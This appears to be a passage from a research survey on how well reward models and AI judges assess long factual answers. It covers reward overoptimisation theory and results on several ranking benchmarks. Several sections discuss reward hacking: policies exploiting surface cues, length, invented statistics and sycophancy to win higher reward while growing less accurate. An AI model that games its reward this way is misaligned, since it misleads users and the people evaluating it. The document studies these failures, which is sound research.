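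More detailed labels can add knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), researchers gave raters passages to check long answers against, and the raters marked the sentences that contained incorrect or unverifiable facts. They agreed with each other more often on these labels than on which of two answers was better. Each kind of labelling took about six minutes per question.

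Without such labels or the relevant knowledge, a reward model can estimate how likely a claim is to be true only from surface cues, such as whether the text is confident, specific, well organised or full of citations. This is reasonable as long as those cues go with better answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that exploited surface cues that did predict the chosen answer in its training data. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar mistake by a robot, which watches a shopper who cannot judge the cheaper package on its merits and concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. Models can also come to rely on these cues more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

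This argument applies mainly to obscure, recent or disputed facts, which a reward model is less likely to know from its training.

### How optimisation enlarges the errors

In the rater example, the false answer won only 56% of comparisons. Optimisation can turn that small advantage into a large one. The best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ weights each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the result DPO starts from. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 11. A policy that initially wrote each version half the time would then write the false one 92% of the time. If all the false answers scored 0.24 higher than all the sound ones, best-of-16 would return a sound answer only when all 16 samples were sound.

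Optimising against a reward model amplifies its correct preferences as well as its wrong ones. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling, increasing N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward model scored agreement above correction, and fewer on prompts where it scored correction higher.

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

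$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that it used to give rarely. Best-of-N has a simple formula. If scores never tie, selection makes an answer that outscores a share $u$ of the starting policy's answers $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

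$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$, this is $2.773 - 0.9375 \approx 1.84$, and for WebGPT's 64 samples it is 3.17. The formula can be badly wrong when the policy has only a few possible answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $N$ is. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the formula should be close for them.

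Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as the divergence grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model from the InstructGPT project define the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against them, and tracked the gold score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the change in gold score:

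$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 achieves nearly 80% of the possible gain.

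Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data each delayed or reduced the decline. An explicit KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO-style training when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

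Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy moving away from the kind of answer the reward model trained on. For instance, length might indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones. Random noise alone does not explain the fall. If the reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, and quality would keep rising.

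Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT's task, which is some evidence that the curves apply to paragraph-length factual answers. However, the experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it leaves out rater error. If the gold model gave higher scores to polished falsehoods, the gold score could keep rising while accuracy fell.

More preference data delays the peak only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted their experiments well, which again used a large reward model as the gold standard. The theory assumes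 that answers have independent, normally distributed quality and that any noise in the labels is random. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

These curves describe typical errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if a few errors are enormous. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true quality is no better.

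Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.08, far less than that of best-of-16. If the reward model's errors followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1,000-point error would be so rare that the same change would require a divergence of about 5,000.

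Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But they tested random strings and short chatbot outputs, not long factual answers, and their search for extreme scores was not exhaustive.

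They also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice, and a dependence between the two would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Long factual answers give a particular reason for doubt, because an invented statistic can raise an answer's score while making it less accurate. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case but does not solve this problem.

### When checking is easier than writing

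One reply is that a judge does not need to be as capable as the writer. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* states the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, confirming a software bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) supports this formally by showing that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether a text is valid. Judging is easier than writing in this sense, but both error rates can be high. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, then by the paper's analysis a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

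*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested whether models can check facts better than they can produce them. Eight open models trained on invented facts could recognise a fact before they could produce it. Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Models did both tasks poorly when the training data had little coverage of the facts, as with old lottery numbers, and did both well when coverage was ample, so the advantage of checking mostly disappeared. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve overall accuracy at either task.

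Models can check an answer from memory more easily than they can write one when the fact appears moderately often in their training data, but their checking is less reliable when the fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A reward model that checks from memory could likewise approve medical advice that doctors have abandoned.

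Davidson and colleagues tested single facts, and small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose a judge with GPT-5.4's accuracy on those basketball scores checks an answer with 39 true claims and one false one. It will probably catch the false claim, but it will also reject about eight true ones. It would wrongly reject fewer claims about better-known facts, and it should do better still with a reliable source for each claim. But finding and reading those sources takes work that the writer may have skipped. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists fact-checking an essay as a task that may take longer than writing it.

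## Ranking tests on factual answers, long answers and research reports

Theory gives reasons to expect reward models to make mistakes on long factual answers, but it does not show how many a typical model makes. Researchers count these mistakes with ranking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. Each prompt comes with two or more answers, one of them labelled as the best by the benchmark's builders. The reward model scores the answers or chooses among them, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which it puts the labelled answer first.

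### What a score means

Random guessing gets 50% of items right when each has two answers, and 25% when each has four. This is the chance level, and the same accuracy means more when chance is lower. Suppose a reward model recognises the best of $k$ answers in a share $p$ of the items and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $p = 50\%$ with two answers per item and $p = 67\%$ with four.

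Extra answers also make each item harder, because the reward model has to score the best answer above all the others. A model that gets 90% of comparisons right would get three independent comparisons all right only 73% of the time. The true figure for a four-answer item is usually somewhat higher, because its three comparisons share the same best answer and so aren't independent. Still, a reward model's accuracy can fall from 90% on a two-answer benchmark to the 70s on a four-answer one even if it is just as good at comparing two answers.

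If a language model labelled the answers from memory, a high accuracy shows only that the reward model agrees with that model's memory.

### RewardBench 2 and its factuality set

The original RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has two answers per prompt. By 2025, the best scalar reward models scored about 95% on it, leaving little room to tell them apart. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, in which most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. It contains nearly 1,900 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

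For the factuality set, Malik and colleagues collected some answers from models responding normally and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o marked each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Each item combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. The researchers then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate. They discarded items where Claude disagreed with GPT-4o, which removed about 30% and left 475.

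Each label therefore rests on the agreement of two language models. If both have learned the same false claim, the label is wrong. The set may also be easier than real use. The discarded items probably included many of the obscure or disputed facts on which a reward model is most likely to fail. A little over half of the set relies on deliberate errors, which reward models recognised more easily than the errors language models make unprompted.

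Malik and colleagues list scores for 25 leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the benchmark's six parts use the one-in-four format:

| Part | What the right answer does | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses or complies appropriately | 90% | 73–97% |
| Focus | Stays on the question | 87% | 73–98% |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 72% | 57–83% |
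| Mathematics | Reaches the correct result | 66% | 53–81% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 41% | 33–55% |

(The sixth part, on questions with several equally good answers, has its own scoring rule.)

Factuality comes in the middle, and the top score of 83% is well above chance. But the two models that made the labels scored surprisingly low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on the benchmark, even though the researchers had kept only the items where it agreed with the label. The same version of GPT-4o that had marked the answers scored 57%.

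A likely reason is that the models judged accuracy during labelling, but in the benchmark they chose the best of the four answers or rated each one from 1 to 10, whichever method worked better for that model. A model asked for the best answer may choose a fuller or clearer one that contains an error it would have flagged if asked about accuracy. Ties between ratings, or verdicts that change from one run to the next, could also explain some of the gap.

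The training data also made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on two collections of preference pairs. Training on one collection gave 75% on factuality and 76% on focus, and training on the other gave 63% and 92%. Training on both gave 74% and 91%. With the combined data, a model almost nine times as large scored seven points higher on factuality.

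### Whether the scores predict anything useful

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also work well in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 by using 113 reward models for best-of-N selection. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores, and the factuality part of the benchmark was the best single predictor.

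The researchers measured that correlation under favourable conditions. They chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many questions right that their answers differed little in quality. Most of the seven tests also have short or checkable answers, such as programs and solutions to mathematics problems. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the correlation was relatively low.

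The results for reinforcement learning were much less tidy. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, then averaged its scores on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. These six reward models cover the range of outcomes:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different model from the policy | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
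| Built on the policy's own model family | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, poor scorer | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same family, very poor scorer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at selecting answers but gave almost no benefit when used in training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other reward models built on a different model from the policy, and a smaller loss when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy. Reward models that matched the policy in both respects led to nearly the same result if they scored about 50 or higher. A low score on RewardBench 2 is therefore a useful warning, but a developer can't assume that a higher score will produce a better policy. None of these experiments trained a policy to write long factual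 answers.

### Long-form RewardBench

The answers in most earlier benchmarks run to tens or hundreds of tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects longer answers for five types of task. The questions came from Quora, a document-based question set, real chatbot conversations, a collection of writing assignments, and several sets of mathematics problems. More than 15 models generated the answers.

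For every task except mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for the prompt and scored each answer against them. The researchers picked an answer at random as the preferred one and added three that had scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the preferred answer with each of the three, and the researchers kept the item only if the preferred answer won every time. In mathematics, where a program could check the result, each item has one correct and one incorrect solution.

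The results below cover the 22 models that Huang and colleagues list as top performers:

| Task | Average length of preferred answers | Average length of rejected answers | Median score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 tokens | 1,013 tokens | 58% | 25% |
| Answers based on supplied documents | 995 | 640 | 72% | 25% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 73% | 25% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 74% | 25% |
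| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 71% | 50% |

The top overall scores are within half a percentage point of each other. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small scalar reward model, scored 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model both scored 74.4%.

These averages do not show how weak most models were at question answering, the task closest to explaining a factual subject at length. Twenty of the 22 models scored between 46% and 61% on it, while two Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored 86% and 88%. Those two scored only 57% and 58% on answers based on documents, where nearly every other model did much better than on plain question answering. The table may have the two columns swapped for these models, in which case no model exceeded 61% on question answering. It is also possible that something in their training suited these questions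 very well.

Huang and colleagues' own table gives little support for their conclusion that reward models lag significantly when judging long answers. The 22 models in the table average 71.8% on RewardBench 2 and 70.2% on the long-form benchmark, and seven of them score higher on the long-form benchmark. The chance levels differ slightly, since guessing would get about 32% of the long-form items right. By the formula above, which corrects for guessing, the average model identifies the best answer in about 56% of the long-form items and 62% of the RewardBench 2 items. This gap is small, and the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, labels and answer writers.

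The drop from the original RewardBench is much larger. The 16 models with scores on both average 89% on the original. But a reward model that picks the better answer in 89% of independent comparisons would do so three times in a row about 70% of the time, so the change from two answers to four could account for most of the drop. An experiment can isolate the effect of length only by changing nothing else, as a separate planted-error test in the paper does.

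The preferred answers are also longer on average in every task, by about 33% to 55% outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues argue that detail matters in a long answer and that longer ones often contain more useful information. This is reasonable, and the experts in Xu and colleagues' study also tended to prefer longer answers. But a reward model can then score well by favouring length. Huang and colleagues do not report the score from always picking the longest answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the 75% reflects anything besides length.

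### Choosing an answer against scoring each one

The results for generative judges above come from showing the judge all the answers and asking for the best. When Huang and colleagues asked the same judges to score each answer alone, accuracy fell sharply:

| Judge | Choosing the best | Scoring each alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
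| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

The main cause is ties, because a generative judge often gives several good answers the same mark, and the benchmark counts an item as wrong if any rejected answer ties with the preferred one. On question answering, GPT-4o's accuracy when scoring was 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A judge that gives four answers 8, 8, 7 and 6 gets no credit, even if one of the 8s is the preferred answer. In best-of-N selection, a developer who broke that tie at random would still get the preferred answer half the time. RewardBench 2 allows for this by giving half a point for a two-way tie.

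The strict rule exaggerates the judges' failure, but ties are still a problem in training, because GRPO cannot favour one of two answers that have the same reward. Scalar reward models almost never give ties because they output decimal numbers.

Huang and colleagues also tried three open models that their developers had trained specifically as judges. Skywork-Critic gave an unusable reply 69% of the time when choosing among four answers and 74% of the time when scoring. The other two did better at choosing but still gave many unusable replies when scoring. These models had mostly learned to compare two answers and often failed to follow instructions for other tasks.

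### Research reports of similar length

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on reports that AI agents write after searching the web. Most of the reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The benchmark has 331 sets of reports, and the reports in each set answer the same research question. There are 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four.

The questions and scoring methods come from two existing benchmarks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores a report $R$ against a good reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. If $S$ is the weighted total, the final score is

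$$\frac{S(R)}{S(R) + S(\text{reference})}$$

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5, or 50 on a 100-point scale. In the other benchmark, experts wrote a rubric of important points for each question, and o3-mini judged which of those points the report covered.

Liu and colleagues then looked for sets that were hard to judge. They removed web addresses from the reports and kept only sets whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. They also left out sets whose best and worst scores differed by more than 10 points in the first benchmark or 30 in the second. Three annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them ranked the reports in each set. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers dropped sets on which the annotators could not reach a consensus.

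This scoring does not directly measure whether a report's claims are true. The first method has no criterion for accuracy, and the second gives credit for covering the right points but does not penalise false statements elsewhere. The annotators might have noticed some errors, but they also worked from the rubrics. The benchmark mainly tests whether a reward model can recognise a thorough and useful report.

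Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest overall, at 78.9%, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 77.8%. The best scalar reward model scored 63.8%. These figures combine picking the best report with putting all the reports in the right order, and guessing would score about 36%. On pairs alone, where chance is 50%, Gemini scored 82% and no scalar model exceeded 68%. GPT-4.1 did best on pairs, with 92%, but it had helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, and it picked the best of three only 60% of the time. The results for sets of four are very rough because there are only 33 such sets.

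Generative judges were again much more accurate when comparing reports than when scoring each one alone. Scoring lowered their accuracy by an average of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on sets of three and 28.4 on sets of four. They tended to give the same few scores, most often 80 and 85. When they compared reports, changing the order moved their accuracy by up to seven points.

Whether generative judges beat scalar reward models therefore depends on how a developer uses them. When one of the Qwen3 judges had to score each report alone, as scalar models do, it got 52.5% on pairs, while the best scalar models got between 64% and 68%. A generative judge is probably the better choice when a developer can show it several reports at once. If each report needs its own score, these results favour a scalar model, although a detailed rubric might help the generative judge.

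### What counted as an error

To see why judges failed, Liu and colleagues read 52 cases in which at least two of three judges had disagreed with the label. They sorted the errors as follows:

| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used different criteria from the rubric | 33 | Preferred recent experiments to the explanation the rubric asked for |
| Lacked outside knowledge | 4 | Called a true box-office figure fabricated |
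| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | Rewarded precise numbers in a report with no references |
| Favoured length or structure | 4 | Preferred a report for its diagrams, code and headings |
| Gave no reasoning | 7 | All from Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The judges never saw the rubrics, so it is debatable whether the largest group are errors. One question was about improving small language models through reinforcement learning or distillation, in which the small model learns from a larger one. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The preferred report covered 10 of 18 weighted points and the other covered 6. But the preferred report repeatedly cited one older model and a blog post, while the rejected report cited 32 different sources, some of them very recent, and gave concrete results. All three judges chose the rejected report, as a knowledgeable reader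 might have done. Selecting cases in which several judges disagreed with the label also makes debatable labels more likely.

The knowledge errors are more directly relevant to factual answers. Two reports on Chinese cinema correctly gave the takings of the film *Ne Zha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan, about $2.1 billion. A Qwen3 judge misread *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion and concluded that the figure was made up. Gemini also rejected the figure as impossibly high. Both judges penalised the preferred report for it but ignored the same figure in the other report. A judge that had looked up the film would have had no reason to penalise either report for it.

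An automatic classification of all the judges' errors gave similar proportions, with 62% due to different criteria and 12% to missing knowledge. Most of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3 and most of the errors about length and structure from DeepSeek-V3, so combining judges from different developers might remove some of these errors. It would not help with the errors due to different criteria, which were about equally common in all three judges. Liu and colleagues suggest including the rubric's main points in the judge's instructions.

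### Why the two long-answer benchmarks disagree

Huang and colleagues report that scalar reward models do better overall on long answers, but the 16 scalar models in their table average 70.2% and the six generative judges 70.3%. The scalar models do slightly better on most tasks, while the generative judges do better in mathematics, where written reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report a large lead for generative judges, with the best one 15 points ahead of the best scalar model.

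Different choices of model do not explain this, because five models appear in both:

| Model | Type | Long-form RewardBench | DeepResearch RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 71.5% | 61.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | 74.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 78.9% |

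The three scalar models lost between 10 and 15 points on the research reports. GPT-4.1 lost three points and Gemini gained five, although the two benchmarks used different releases of Gemini.

Answer length may explain the difference. Preferred answers in Long-form RewardBench tend to be longer, so a scalar model that has learned to favour length gets many items right. Liu and colleagues removed most of that advantage by keeping answer lengths within 10% of each other. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but neither paper tests it. Rescoring Long-form RewardBench using only answers of similar length would test it directly. The hypothesis would also need to explain why the generative judges, which can favour length too, did not lose as much.

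Other differences could matter too. Research reports are probably less like the scalar models' training data than chat answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored many of the research reports, and the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash came first. Liu and colleagues point out that neither of their two main labelling models was among those tested and that people checked the labels. Similarities within a model family could still help Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they can't explain why the Qwen3 judges did almost as well.

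### When the judge has a reference answer

People made the labels in *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), whereas language models made most of those in the three benchmarks above. It contains 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions, which come from Reddit (in English) and exam papers (in Chinese). Each question has a reference answer that experts checked. Annotators with relevant training picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in each answer, and either chose the better answer or called a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes.

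Fan and colleagues gave the reference to the automatic judges too. Three people with doctorates matched the labels 79.9% of the time. GPT-5 managed 62.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.6% and GPT-4o 57.5%, while two Skywork scalar reward models got 54.0% and 52.2%. The judges rarely recognised ties. GPT-4o recognised the most of any model in that comparison, but only 9% of those in English and 15% of those in Chinese. Missed ties were not the main reason the judges did worse than people, because GPT-4o still got only 63.9% when Fan and colleagues removed the ties. The scalar models then got 57.6% and 55.4%, and guessing would get 50%.

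A lack of outside knowledge cannot explain most of these failures, since the judges were given the reference. Fan and colleagues found two common errors: misidentifying the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect information. In one example, GPT-4o preferred an answer on police manhunts partly because it thought the reference called tracking credit cards ineffective, though the reference did not mention credit cards. Breaking answers into facts did not solve the problem either. FineSurE, which does this using GPT-4o, scored 45.4%, lower than GPT-4o with ordinary instructions.

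With ties removed, picking the longer answer matched this benchmark's labels 49.8% of the time, so length was no help. The scalar models did badly here, as the length hypothesis would predict, but they had also not learned to use a reference answer, which could explain their scores just as well. The labels measure how well an answer covers one reference, so an answer gets no credit for true and useful information that the reference lacks.

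SciArena-Eval, a 2025 benchmark based on researchers' votes between answers about scientific literature, gives similar results without references. OpenAI's o3, the best judge in its original tests, agreed with about 65% of the votes.

These benchmarks tested no models released after 2025, and many of the scalar reward models date from 2024. The results may therefore underestimate current judges, especially generative ones, which improve as general-purpose models do. Unclear criteria are more likely to remain a problem, since a more capable judge still has to guess which criteria the labels reflect.

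### Checking one citation at a time

A narrower task removes much of that guesswork. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a claim and the web page cited for it, and the judge decides whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. The paper tests single verdicts instead of rankings, but developers can use such verdicts as rewards. Its eight judges were also newer and included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

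Leung and colleagues generated a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its claims. In one case, the report said that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cited a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one. The page is relevant but does not support the claim. Six language models labelled 624 pairs of claims and citations for both relevance and support. A person then reviewed every label and settled the 378 disagreements.

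The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the most subtle alterations, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly all of those with cruder ones. They were much worse at accepting claims that the page did support. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. At those rates, in a research report with 40 sound citations, GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly reject about seven and GPT-OSS-120B about 19. Leung and colleagues warn that training on such verdicts could teach a policy to hedge or to cite less.

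More expensive judges were not reliably more accurate, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The main accuracy measure was F1, which balances the share of supported claims a judge accepts against the share of its acceptances that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On factual support, the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest judges, scored highest on relevance, at 0.91.

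GPT-5-mini led on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 led on support, but they were also the only two of the eight models that had helped make the labels. On the disputed pairs, where a person decided the label, GPT-5-mini kept its lead, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.67 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.78. The estimates of false alarms on support come from only about 115 supported pairs, all from one report that the researchers designed to be difficult.

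### Long inputs are a different problem

A judge can also struggle because it has a lot to read. *LONGRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Long-RewardBench, which is different from the similarly named Long-form RewardBench. Long-RewardBench supplies up to 128,000 tokens of material with a question, though the answer may be short. For example, judging a two-sentence answer about a 200-page contract involves a long input, while judging an essay on penicillin written from memory involves a long answer. A judge that has to read several web pages to check the essay faces both problems.

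Tang and colleagues asked four open generative judges to choose between pairs of answers to questions about a single document. With less than 1,000 tokens of material, most did well, and one got nearly everything right. At 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, all four scored below 50%. On a second task, reasoning over long texts, Llama 3.3 70B scored zero at 128,000 tokens. The judges often ignored the supplied text, gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation, or replied in the wrong format, which helps explain why they could do worse than guessing.

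On the full benchmark, where chance is 37.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9%. Further training on long inputs raised Qwen3-8B from 31.3% to 43.9%, so a small model could match or beat a much larger one, but its score was still only about six points above chance. The labels may explain some of the low scores, because Tang and colleagues ranked the answers with automatic measures such as word overlap with a known good answer. A judge could therefore lose marks for preferring a correct answer that used different words.

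## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

Answers in a ranking benchmark differ in many ways at once. The winning answers in Long-form RewardBench, for instance, were longer and came more often from large commercial models, so a reward model's choices don't show which difference it responded to. An experiment can settle this by giving the reward model two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect, so that any difference in score must come from that change.

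The two kinds of evidence can give very different results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the paper's experiment, people compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon, and they preferred the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The raters and questions were different, but a likely explanation is that jargon in the training data often came with detail or expertise, which people value.

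Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. A language model that rewrites an answer to make it longer may also tidy the phrasing, and the tidying may affect the reward model's score. *RATE* (2024) introduced a method that rewrites the answer twice, first to lengthen it and then to shorten the result, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose the extra length raises the score by 0.2 and the tidying raises it by 0.5. The long version would then score 0.7 higher than the original, but only 0.2 higher than the second rewrite, which is also tidy. This works only if the second rewrite doesn't tidy the text any further.

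### Planting one false statement

A false statement is easier to isolate, because it takes only one sentence. Huang and colleagues planted such statements in long answers to 100 prompts from Long-form RewardBench, leaving out the mathematics prompts because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit the text at a chosen point. The researchers inserted it in one copy of the answer and put a similar but true statement at the same point in the other. Without the true statement, the copies would also have differed in length and flow.

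A 1,000-token answer had one insertion point and an 8,000-token answer had eight, evenly spaced. Across all answer lengths, this makes 36 points per prompt, or 3,600 pairs for factual errors. A parallel set with harmful phrases brought the total to 7,200 pairs. These totals imply that each pair contained a single error, so in the longest answers the reward model had to detect one false statement in about 6,000 words.

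Huang and colleagues tested two models. GPT-4o, a generative judge, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end, a pattern that researchers had already seen when language models read long documents. The scalar reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024. Its accuracy fell much less as answers grew longer, but it caught errors near the end of an answer more reliably than earlier ones.

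Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned this from its training data, where both texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only after it. Another possible reason is that scalar reward models usually compute the score from their internal state at the last token, which may give later text more influence. Either way, training a policy against such a model does less to discourage false claims early in an answer. A wrong date in the first paragraph could lower the reward less than an equally serious error in the last.

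Results from two models, both from 2024, can't establish that generative judges generally weaken with length or that scalar models generally favour the end. The task was also probably easier than real judging, because the two copies differed in only one sentence, while rival answers usually differ throughout. The errors were also deliberate, like the easier ones in Malik and colleagues' factuality set.

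The effect of position also seems to vary with the task. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged answers accompanied by reasoning that contained false statements. It accepted 61% of answers when the false statements came at the start of the reasoning and 86% when they came at the end. Adding more false statements did not consistently lower the acceptance rate.

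Huang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model needs long answers in its training data. They split 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained scalar and generative models on each group. On Long-form RewardBench, the scalar models scored about the same whichever group they had trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer answers. Generative models built on Qwen also scored well above those built on Llama. A developer could probably train a scalar model on shorter, cheaper pairs, but the researchers made the training pairs in much the same way as the benchmark, so the result may not hold for human labels.

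### Hedged answers

A reward model can also give a true statement a lower score because of its phrasing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward models score answers that admit uncertainty. The questions came from four sets with known answers, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each answer appeared both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

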